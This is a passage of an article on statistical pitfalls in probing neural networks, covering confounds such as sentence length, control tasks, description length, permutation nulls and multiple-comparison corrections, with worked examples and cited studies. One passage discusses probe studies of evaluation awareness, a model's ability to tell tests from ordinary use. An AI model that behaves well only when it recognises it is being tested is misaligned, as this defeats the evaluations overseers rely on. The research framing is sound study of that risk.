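# Statistical controls for confounds and multiple comparisons in probing and concept-subspace studies

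## What does a successful probe show?

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds about its inputs. A network processes an input in successive steps, called layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, the activation, for every word or word fragment. In Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 numbers. A probe is a simple model that a researcher trains to predict a labelled property of the input, the concept, from these numbers while the network stays fixed. The concept may be sentiment, part of speech or the truth of a statement. A high score alone is not enough evidence that the network encodes the concept, though researchers often draw that conclusion when a probe predicts well.

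Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* dates what were perhaps the first such studies to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016) applied the idea to the layers of image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a machine without changing it. Neuroscientists had already been decoding what a person sees or thinks from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes as heavily inspired by that work. It also gives a typical modern result, in which a linear classifier on the activations of layer 12 of Llama-3-8B distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

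### How a linear probe works

Write h for an activation with d numbers. A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and answers yes if the total is above zero:

score(h) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b = w·h + b

Training the probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b that give the fewest or smallest errors on labelled examples. For a concept with several values, such as part of speech, the probe computes one score per value and converts the scores into probabilities.

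The weights form a vector with as many entries as the activation, so they define a direction in activation space. Moving along this direction raises the score, and researchers call it a concept direction. One simpler way to find such a direction is to average the activations for each of two classes and subtract one average from the other. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang et al., 2025) does this and scores new inputs by their dot product with the difference. A concept may also need several directions, which together span a concept subspace. If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, the part of an activation h that lies in it is VVᵀh.

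A linear probe's accuracy on its training examples is almost uninformative. A probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labels for 800 sentences, even random ones, because it has more weights than training sentences. Researchers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and report the probe's accuracy on those, called held-out accuracy.

Even a held-out score needs a baseline for comparison. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. If 90% of the sentences are polite, a probe that always predicts "polite" reaches 90% accuracy without using the activations.

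### Null hypotheses and p-values

Researchers usually judge a score by how easily it could have arisen if there were nothing to find. The null hypothesis defines "nothing to find", for instance as the labels having no relation to the activations. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. By convention, many fields call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

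Suppose a probe classifies 20 held-out sentences, half polite and half rude, and gets 14 right. If every answer were a coin flip, 14 or more would be correct in 5.8% of experiments, so p = 0.058. With 180 correct out of 200, p is about 10⁻³³.

The American Statistical Association's position paper, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), warns against reading a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, or as a measure of how large or important an effect is. Both misreadings are easy to make with probing results. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis or against one of the assumptions used in the calculation. It does not show which alternative explanation is correct, and choosing among those explanations is most of the difficulty in probing.

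### A network that stores only length

A made-up example shows how much a good score can mislead. A researcher collects 1,000 sentences, 500 polite and 500 rude. Polite people tend to use more words, so 90% of the polite sentences are long and 90% of the rude ones are short. The researcher trains a probe on 800 sentences and holds out 200, which divide as follows.

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
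| Polite | 90 | 10 |
| Rude | 10 | 90 |

Now suppose that the network stores the length of a sentence and nothing about its politeness. Its activation is s·u plus unrelated noise, where u is a fixed direction and s is +1 for a long sentence and −1 for a short one. The best a probe can do is call long sentences polite and short ones rude, which gets 180 of 200 right, or 90%.

The direction looks just as convincing. The activations of the polite sentences average (0.9 − 0.1)u = 0.8u and those of the rude ones average −0.8u, so the difference is 1.6u. This vector is the network's length direction, and a researcher who published it as the politeness direction would be mislabeling it.

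Significance testing does not help. The natural check is to shuffle the labels among the sentences, retrain the probe, and measure its accuracy. Shuffled labels give accuracies around 50%, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, so the real score of 90% is about eleven standard deviations higher. In 999 shuffles, no score will come near 90%, and the p-value will be 0.001, the smallest possible with that many shuffles.

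The test result is correct. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes label shuffling as a test of whether a classifier has found real class structure in the data. This classifier has, because the politeness labels and the activations are both related to length. But shuffling breaks the labels' link to length along with their every other link, so the shuffled data cannot show how well a probe could do using length alone.

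In the field's terms, politeness is decodable from these activations, because a linear probe can predict it in this collection, but it is not encoded, because the activations carry no information about politeness beyond what length supplies. This shows in the probe's 20 errors, which are all short polite sentences or long rude ones. The probe labels all 100 long sentences polite, although 10 are rude. On a collection where polite and rude sentences had the same lengths, its accuracy would fall to 50%.

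### Five explanations of a good score

Length is one of several factors that can give a probe a good score even if it doesn't detect the concept. The table lists the possible factors for the politeness probe and the controls that address them.

| Explanation | What it would mean here | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is encoded | The activations separate polite from rude sentences of equal length | The explanation left standing if the controls below rule out the others |
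| The probe learned the task | The activations record which words occur, and the probe works out from its training labels which words are polite | Control tasks: train the same probe on arbitrary labels and see how well it does |
| A confound did the work | The activations record length, which varies with politeness | Matching the lengths of the two classes; removing from the activations what length predicts; measuring what the activations add to length |
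| The result was the best of many | The researcher tried every layer and reported the highest score | Corrections that limit the family-wise error rate (the probability of any false positive) or the false discovery rate (the expected share of false positives among the findings) |
| Chance | A small held-out set happened to suit the probe | Permutation tests, which shuffle the labels, and other empirical null distributions |

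Several of these can be true at once, and controlling for one does little to rule out the others. None of these controls tests whether the network uses what the probe found; that requires intervening on the activations.

Alain and Bengio point out that a layer can never contain more information about a label than the input it came from. The raw text of a sentence already contains everything the network could know about its politeness, so finding that information in a layer shows very little. The network can, however, rearrange the information until a simple classifier can read it. A more powerful probe can do more of this rearranging itself, and so might learn the task without relying on the network to do it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) note in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations lose nothing of the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough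 training data can learn any task from them. Testing on held-out sentences doesn't rule this out, because a probe that has itself learned that "please" is polite will be right about "please" in new sentences too.

Confounds remain a problem in current research, including work on evaluation awareness, a language model's capacity to distinguish a test from ordinary use. This capacity matters because a model that behaves well only when tested would defeat the purpose of testing. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from real users' chatbot messages, matching the two sets for length so that the probes could not rely on it. The layer-24 probe had learned to detect the format of benchmark questions. When another model rewrote user messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems, with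 no mention of a test, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluation. It classified none of a set of conversational test items as evaluation, and rewriting the user messages in an academic tone had almost no effect.

Training a new probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label, reduced the error on the rewritten messages to 7.2%. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the model represents being tested, because the four kinds came from different sources and the probe, having seen examples of each, could have learned to recognise the sources.

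Nguyen and colleagues had studied the same concept in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and did compare their probe with simple baselines. They scored each by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt, where 0.5 is chance. The probe scored 0.816, prompt length 0.584 and a count of special characters 0.598. These figures make length an unlikely explanation for the probe's score, but they do not rule out multiple-choice layout or other kinds of structure. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classed as tests often had more structured or formatted elements. Devbunova's experiment shows that a comparison with length could not have ruled out that the earlier probe tracked format. It does not show that the probe did so, because it used a different model and different training data.

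A probe can also find information beyond what a confound explains. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (Li, Wu and Cui, 2026) tested whether sentence embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole sentence, carry the number of separate propositions that human annotators find in it. Longer sentences contain more propositions, and the correlation between the two was 0.749. A simple count of tokens (words and word fragments) had a higher raw correlation with the human counts than the embedding probes did. After Li and colleagues removed the part that length explained, the probes' predictions still correlated with the human counts at 0.40 to 0.49. Given two sentences of the same length, which a token count cannot tell apart, the probes picked the one with more propositions 67% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

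Searching over many probes raises the best score even when there is no confound. The probe with 14 of 20 right is an example, since coin flips get at least 14 of 20 right 5.8% of the time. A researcher who tries one probe on each of 32 layers has an 85% chance that at least one does this well by luck, if the layers behave independently. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true chance is lower, but still far above 5.8%. Wasserstein and Lazar call p-values "essentially uninterpretable" when researchers run several analyses and report only those that pass a threshold.

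Nguyen and colleagues ran a larger search. They trained 480 probes, one for each combination of six training sets and 80 layers, and for each training set kept the layer with the highest AUROC on one dataset. The 0.816 comes from that same dataset, so it is the best of 80 results. Their random baseline, a control probe with matching statistics at the chosen layer, scored 0.517, but they did not select its best result from 80 layers. They also tested the selected probes on other datasets, which is the right remedy, and found that some transferred much better than others.

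### The dead salmon

Neuroimaging faced the problem of many tests well before interpretability did. An fMRI analysis divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, typically about 130,000 per scan, and tests each one for a difference in signal between a task and rest. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis. At p < 0.001 with no correction for the number of tests, 16 of 8,064 voxels showed a significant difference in signal, and several of them formed a cluster inside the brain cavity.

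At a threshold of 0.001, about 8 of 8,064 voxels would pass by chance. Sixteen passed, some of them next to each other, which is not very surprising because the standard processing blurs the image, so neighbouring voxels share noise and false positives tend to cluster. When Bennett and colleagues controlled the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate, no voxel remained significant, even at a lenient level of 0.25.

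In the journal article of the same title, Bennett and colleagues counted how many fMRI studies from 2008 had corrected for multiple comparisons. They found 193 of 260 (74%) in *NeuroImage*, 15 of 25 in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience*, and 9 of 42 at one conference poster session. Every major software package already included the corrections, and they suggest that researchers left them off because they did not want to lose results. They also warn that correction does not fix a related error, in which researchers select voxels for their high correlation with a task and then report that same correlation as a finding. Researchers make the same error in a probing study when they choose a layer by its score and then report that score.

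*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with an untrained copy of the language model BERT in place of the fish. Uncorrected tests showed "significant" correlations between the model's activations and the sentiment of film reviews. The paper treats these correlations as easy to deal with, since a standard correction would remove them. It distinguishes them from a harder problem, in which researchers measure a different quantity from the one their claim is about.

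The politeness probe has the harder problem, which correcting for multiple comparisons can't fix. If the researcher had run a million tests and applied a strict correction by multiplying the p-value by a million, the 10⁻³³ from the coin-flip calculation would become 10⁻²⁷. The result would still be significant, even though the network stores only length.

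## How much of the accuracy comes from the probe?

The politeness probe misled because of length, but a probe can also mislead by learning the task from its training labels. The Stanford NLP Group's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to training a network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures. Nobody would conclude that the camera had learned to recognise objects. To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang also gave it a "control task", which the network being probed cannot have learned because they made it up at random.

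### Control tasks

For part-of-speech tagging, the method has five steps.

1. List every distinct word in the collection.
2. Draw a random tag for each word from the 45 tags of the real task, keeping their real frequencies. "Dog" might become an adverb.
3. Give every occurrence of a word that word's tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these tags, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
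5. Subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags follow no grammar, so a probe can do well only by recognising which word an activation came from and memorising that word's tag. Each word keeps the same tag throughout, and most words in the held-out sentences also occur in the training sentences, so memorised tags carry over. If the researcher instead shuffled tags among individual occurrences, as in a permutation test, memorisation would not help on held-out sentences, and even a very powerful probe would score at chance.

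Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that combine each word with its context. They used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences annotated for grammar, with 39,832 training sentences. They compared linear probes with multilayer probes, which first pass the activation through one or two hidden layers and can therefore combine features in ways a linear probe cannot. These are some of the results for part of speech on ELMo's first layer, in percent.

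| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, activation first reduced to 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

With 1,000 hidden units, the multilayer probe beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the random task. Its advantage in tagging could easily come from memorising words. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on the real task, so the probe had far more capacity than tagging needs.

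Dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not make multilayer tagging probes more selective. Smaller hidden layers did, as did weight decay, which penalises large weights, at the right strength. Training on fewer sentences helped for part of speech but badly hurt accuracy on a second task, predicting which other word each word depends on grammatically. Stopping training early had little effect on tagging but helped multilayer probes on the dependency task.

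For the dependency task, the control randomly assigned each distinct word to point always to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real dependencies and 93.0% on the random rules, for a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% and 82.4%. The multilayer probe's 3.3-point lead on the real task may reflect structure that a bilinear probe cannot reach or learning by the probe, and selectivity does not distinguish between these explanations.

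Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear tagging probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses it to guess the tag. The numbers are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The ranking didn't change for the bilinear dependency probe, which had higher accuracy and selectivity on the first layer. Conditional probing, which gives the probe the word's identity, later addressed the question more directly.

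Control accuracy is supposed to measure the probe's ability to memorise, but it also depends on the activations. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, repeated a control task on a copy of the language model GPT-2 with random weights. Control accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a multilayer one. It would have stayed the same if memorising depended only on the probe. A low control accuracy can therefore mean that the probe is weak, or that the activations make it hard to tell words apart.

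### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort in bits. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. That is one bit at p = 0.5 and 0.07 bits at p = 0.95.

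Bob does not start with a trained probe, so the cost of the probe has to count too. Online coding includes it indirectly. Alice sends the labels in blocks, and after each block both of them train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next block. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

where K is the number of possible labels, tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on those tᵢ labels. The sum runs from the first block to the last but one. The first block costs log₂ K bits per label because there is no probe yet.

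In a made-up example, Alice sends noun-or-verb labels for 800 word occurrences, first the real labels and then random ones, with every occurrence of a word getting the same random label. For simplicity, we assume the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

| Labels | Probe trained on | Real: probability | Real: bits | Random: probability | Random: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
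| 1–100 | nothing | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.8 | 32 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.9 | 30 | 0.6 | 147 |
| 401–800 | 400 labels | 0.95 | 30 | 0.7 | 206 |
| Total | | | 192 | | 553 |

Encoding the labels without a probe would take 800 bits. Even if both probes reached the same accuracy after training on all 800 labels, the random labels would have taken nearly three times as many bits to encode as the real labels, because the probe needed more examples to learn them.

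Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tagging tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's input layer, which holds word vectors without context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the code was shorter for the real tags, at 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the random ones. Accuracy ranked the random tags above the real ones in eight of ten probe settings on this layer, and code length did so in none. A second coding method, which explicitly includes the probe's weights in the code length, gave the same ranking.

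Description length did not settle which ELMo layer is better. The real tags took 96,000 bits on the first layer and 115,000 on the second, which favors the first layer, whereas selectivity favored the second. But the random tags also took fewer bits on the first layer (515,000 against 717,000), which suggests that words are easier to identify there. That would shorten the code for the real tags as well. A related measure, from *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020), is the number of training examples a probe needs to reach a chosen error.

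### Should a probe be simple?

Control tasks and description length both favour probes that have little to learn. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that this preference is a mistake. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and an activation R, which is the number of bits by which knowing R reduces the uncertainty about T:

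I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before R is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe q gives only an upper bound on H(T | R), its cross-entropy H_q(T | R), so H(T) − H_q(T | R) never overestimates the mutual information. Probes that predict better give closer estimates, so a researcher should use the best probe available, however complex. On this view there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding it.

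Alain and Bengio had noted that a layer cannot hold more information about a label than the input does. Pimentel and colleagues add that if no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle recover each sentence from its activations, so the activations hold exactly as much information as the text. In that case, a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the network.

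Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising words. The two groups interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang's multilayer probe often tagged "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made less often. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the multilayer probe was itself combining signs of plurality and of proper nouns. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the more complex probe makes fewer errors overall, and so misrepresents the activations less.

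Pimentel and colleagues' own experiment shows why it is hard to ignore ease of learning. They compared the language model BERT with fastText, which assigns each word a fixed vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's activations cannot hold less information about part of speech than fastText's vectors, because the activations determine the word, but the estimate for BERT was lower in six languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from limited data, and recommend that future work define "ease of extraction". The two camps may differ little in practice, since *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) derived that selectivity and this kind of comparison with word vectors have very similar errors if both use the same loss.

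Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied a definition that makes room for ease of extraction. Choose a family V of allowed probes, such as all linear ones. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average cost, in bits per label, that any probe in V can achieve when predicting Y from X, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest cost for probes that ignore X. The usable information is

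I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

V-information equals mutual information if V contains every possible function, but computation can increase it if V is smaller. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which holds the same information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it.

The same thing can happen inside a network. Suppose an activation has two numbers, a and b, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the label is "yes" when they are equal. The mutual information between the activation and the label is one bit, but the usable information for linear probes is zero. A linear probe can get three of the four combinations right by answering "yes" only when both numbers are +1. However, probabilities computed from a weighted sum of a and b can't bring the average log loss below one bit per label, which is no better than ignoring the activation. If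 the next layer computes the product ab, a linear probe can read the label from it perfectly, and the usable information rises to one bit.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use this definition in *Conditional probing* to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They accept the mathematics but deny that probing should estimate mutual information. Numbering every sentence would preserve all the information in the text, but the numbers would be far less useful than BERT's activations. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about the form in which a network stores a concept.

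Usable information seems the better account of what most researchers want from a probe. However, it gives no rule for choosing the family of probes, and Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a correct one. A result with a linear probe supports a claim about linear decodability only. Usable information also ignores how many examples the probe needs, which description length measures. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the definition to comparisons between networks.

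### Selectivity and the politeness probe

None of these measures would catch the error in the politeness example, where the network stores only sentence length. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. One way would be to assign a random label to each possible first word and give that label to every sentence that starts with the word. Because the network stores only length, its activations contain nothing about first words, and the control probe scores about 50%. The politeness probe scores 90%, so its selectivity is 40 points, higher than any result in the ELMo table.

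The other measures have the same problem. A linear probe has about 0.53 bits of usable information about politeness here, out of a possible one bit, and the code for the labels is short because the rule "long means polite" takes few examples to learn. Both results are correct, but they come from length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, says that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property. High selectivity does not indicate that in this example, because selectivity controls for memorising and the probe relies on length without memorising anything.

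Researchers who suspect a particular confound can design a control for it. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, using activations that Llama 3.1 8B computes while writing out its reasoning. They copied each activation into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and labelled it by whether the model then answered correctly. Linear probes predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks. However, the model answers correctly more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe might only be estimating an activation's position.

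The first control gives all activations at the same position the same random label. Probes trained on these labels reached an accuracy of 0.615, so position can be partly decoded from the activations. The second control shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks every other link between activations and labels. Probes trained on the shuffled labels reached 0.552, which is 0.284 below the probes trained on the true labels. That difference cannot come from position alone, but it could still come from other features that vary at a given position, such as which word the model is writing.

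The second control would show that the politeness probe's accuracy comes from sentence length. If the researcher shuffled the politeness labels among sentences of equal length, a retrained probe would still score about 90%, and the gap between its accuracy and the original probe's would be zero.

### Control tasks in 2026

Some current work uses control tasks much as Hewitt and Liang designed them. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) follows 12 concepts through 19 stages of training in two Pythia language models and measures decodability by selectivity. In its control tasks, each word has a fixed random label, or each pair or triple of words does when the concept involves sequences.

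Other studies avoid the need for a control task. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) probed for the number of times a letter occurs in a word, and made sure that no word appeared in both the training and the test data. Memorising words therefore couldn't help the probe at test time, which is a sound reason to skip the control. But the probe could still use correlated features such as word length, since longer words tend to contain more of any given letter.

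In several other papers, the control has become plain label shuffling. *Refit the Probe* (2026) cites Hewitt and Liang but exchanges whole sequences of labels between inputs, and its control accuracy on a yes-or-no task stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns a random answer letter to each of 191 test questions. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffles three classes and reports a control accuracy of 33.2%. In these designs, memorising the training labels does not help a probe predict the held-out ones, so the control probe scores near chance however powerful it is. Subtracting its accuracy from the real probe's therefore shows little more than how far the real probe is above chance.

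*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same shuffle but more precisely describes it as a check on whether the score depends on the match between labels and activations. It also adds a comparison with simple lexical features of the text, which can reveal a confound that shuffling would miss.

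## What score would the same analysis give with no effect?

Several of these recent papers shuffle the labels as a control, to see what scores the analysis produces when there is no effect. Repeating the shuffle many times gives an empirical null distribution. Researchers can also build a null distribution by restricting the shuffles, inventing categories, or replacing the network with a random one. These methods define "no effect" differently, so the same probe can pass one test easily and fail another.

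### From null scores to a p-value

Suppose a researcher repeats the analysis B times under the null hypothesis. The p-value of the real score is

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

With B = 20 repetitions, p = 2/21 = 0.095 if one null score equals or beats the real score, and p = 1/21 = 0.048 if none does. The numerator is at least 1, so even a probe that is always right can't get a lower p-value. With 100 repetitions, the minimum is 1/101 = 0.0099.

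The added 1 stands for the real score. If the null hypothesis is true, the real score comes from the same distribution as the others, so it is equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks and has a 1/21 chance of ranking first. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) makes the same point by counting the original order of the labels as one of the shuffles.

Many researchers leave out the 1 and report the plain fraction of null scores that reach the real one. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed that this raises the false-positive rate. Under the null hypothesis, with B repetitions, the fraction is equally likely to be 0, 1/B, 2/B and so on up to 1. With B = 20 and a threshold of 0.05, both 0 and 1/20 count as significant. Together they have a probability of 2/21, so the false-positive rate is 9.5%, almost twice the intended 5%. With B = 1,000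 it is 5.1%.

A worse problem than that small excess is that the fraction can be exactly zero, and a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple tests. In an example from Phipson and Smyth, a study tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had any effect.

### Repeating the whole analysis

The null scores are comparable with the real score only if the researcher repeats every step that could have raised the real score, starting with training the probe. A probe with 4,096 weights scores 100% on its 800 training sentences even if the activations are pure noise. If the researcher shuffles the labels of those sentences but keeps the same probe, it will match about half of the new labels, and the real 100% will look highly significant. If the researcher retrains the probe on each set of shuffled labels, it scores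 100% every time, all the null scores tie with the real one, and p = 1.

This is less dramatic with held-out sentences. Shuffling only their labels and keeping the trained probe is a valid test of that probe's predictions, provided the researcher did not use the held-out score to choose the probe. But researchers often do. If the probe that got 14 of 20 right was the best of 32, one for each layer, the researcher should also refit all 32 in each null draw and keep the best score. This raises the p-value from 0.058 to about 0.85 if the layers behave independently.

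### What each null tests

Different nulls preserve different properties of the data. Any property a null preserves, such as the link between labels and length, can raise the null scores too, so it cannot explain why the real score is higher.

| Null | What it preserves | Hypothesis that a low p-value counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Free label shuffling | The activations and the number of examples with each label | The labels have no relation to the activations |
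| Shuffling within strata, such as sentences of equal length | Also the share of each label in each stratum | The labels have no relation to the activations beyond what the strata explain |
| Shuffling the labels of whole groups, such as documents | Also the fact that examples in a group share a label | The labels of groups have no relation to their activations |
| Matched random categories | The size of the real category and its mix of surface features, such as word length | Any category with those surface features is equally decodable |
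| Random vectors in place of activations | The labels and the size of the activations | The probe does as well on unrelated inputs |
| Random weights throughout the network | The architecture and the inputs | An untrained network is equally good for the probe |
| Random weights in the layers, with trained word vectors | Also what the word vectors learned | The trained layers add nothing that random layers would not |

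Random vectors are a weak null if every example gets a new one, because a probe can't learn anything that carries over to held-out data. If each word has one fixed random vector, the probe can memorise words, much as it does in a control task.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several of these nulls and adds partially trained networks and random rotations of the activations. Rotations would be a poor null for most linear probes, because an ordinary linear probe trained on activations that have all been rotated the same way can fit correspondingly rotated weights and score exactly as before. A rotation is more useful for testing claims about individual neurons, since it mixes the neurons together.

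### When labels can be shuffled

Free shuffling assumes that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely under the null hypothesis. Phipson and Smyth state a slightly stronger condition, that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. Text often violates both conditions because sentences from the same document resemble each other and tend to share a label.

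Suppose a researcher collects 100 emails of ten sentences each and labels every sentence with the tone of its email. The network stores only which email a sentence came from, perhaps through names and topics. If the researcher splits the sentences at random, most emails have sentences on both sides, so the probe can memorise each email's tone and score close to 100%. Shuffling the sentence labels individually gives null scores near 50%, because sentences from the same email no longer share a label. If the researcher instead shuffles the labels of whole emails, those sentences still share a label, so the refitted probe again scores close to 100% and the apparent effect disappears. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks use the same logic, with words in place of emails. It is better to keep each email entirely on one side of the split, which would bring the real score down to about 50%.

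Measurements taken in sequence have a similar problem. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracked six kinds of change in a language model's output weights during training and looked for a period in which all six were high. Neighbouring points in training resemble each other, so shuffling them would have produced unrealistically jagged curves. The researchers instead slid each curve along the time axis by its own random amount, wrapping the end around to the beginning, which preserves each curve's shape and breaks only the alignment between curves. In two models from Pythia, an open family with public copies saved throughout training, the real period beat all 200 randomly shifted versions (p = 0.005). In OLMo-2-7B, from another family, p was 0.12.

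### Shuffling within strata

The politeness probe passed a free shuffling test although the network stored only length. Shuffling within strata, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did with positions in a model's reasoning, can correct this. The researcher shuffles the labels of the 500 long sentences among themselves and does the same for the 500 short ones. This changes which long sentences are labeled polite but keeps their number at 450.

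A refitted probe therefore again learns to label long sentences as polite. On 100 long and 100 short held-out sentences, it gets 180 right on average (90%), with a standard deviation of 3.8 sentences (1.9 percentage points). The null distribution is now centred on 90% instead of 50%, so the real score of 180 is in the middle of it, and the p-value is about 0.55.

The test can still detect politeness if the network encodes it. A probe that got 194 of the 200 right would score 3.7 standard deviations above the same null average.

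The result depends on how well the strata capture the confound. If the polite sentences are the longest of the long ones, length still helps the probe inside the "long" stratum, and shuffling removes that help along with any real politeness signal. Narrower strata reduce the problem but leave fewer labels to exchange. If every sentence has its own stratum, shuffling changes nothing and p is always 1. Researchers can only stratify on confounds they have thought of and measured.

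### Matched controls for word categories

He and colleagues combined this kind of shuffle with two other controls in a study of a language model's readout, a matrix with one row of weights for each token the model can produce. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying its row by the final activation. They wanted to know when during training these rows begin to separate kinds of words, so they probed the rows instead of activations.

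The word categories came from WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning, for instance into nouns for animals. For each of 35 categories, a linear probe had to separate that category's tokens from all others in Pythia-160M. Each probe's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on members and on non-members, so guessing scores 0.5 however small the category is. The median score over the categories rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end.

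Tokens in the same category might also be similar in frequency or length, or in whether they start with a space. He and colleagues checked this in three ways.

1. They trained a probe on such surface features alone. It predicted some categories well early in training, but from step 512 onward the median accuracy of the readout probes was higher.
2. They replaced each category with random tokens that had a similar mix of surface features.
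3. They shuffled the category labels among tokens with similar surface features.

The second and third controls used 20 draws per category. By step 512, 33 of the 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of both null distributions, and by step 1,000 all 35 did. With 20 draws the lowest possible p-value is 0.048, so the result for any one category is modest evidence. However, only about two of the 35 categories would be expected to pass either test by chance.

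One category, WordNet's "relation", passed for the wrong reason. Its 24 tokens came from only 14 words, because variants such as "dog", "Dog" and "dog" with a leading space are separate tokens. The probe could learn one variant in training and recognise another in the test. When He and colleagues kept all variants of a word on the same side of the split, accuracy for this category was 0.500 at every point in training. Neither null had revealed the problem, because both assigned tokens individually, which separated the variants. This is the same problem as in the email example, and it occurred despite unusually careful controls. The other categories were less affected, and the median final accuracy fell only from 0.874 to 0.841.

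### Comparing with a random network

All the nulls so far in this section keep the trained network. Replacing it with a randomised one tests whether training mattered. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such experiments, each with 100 randomised networks.

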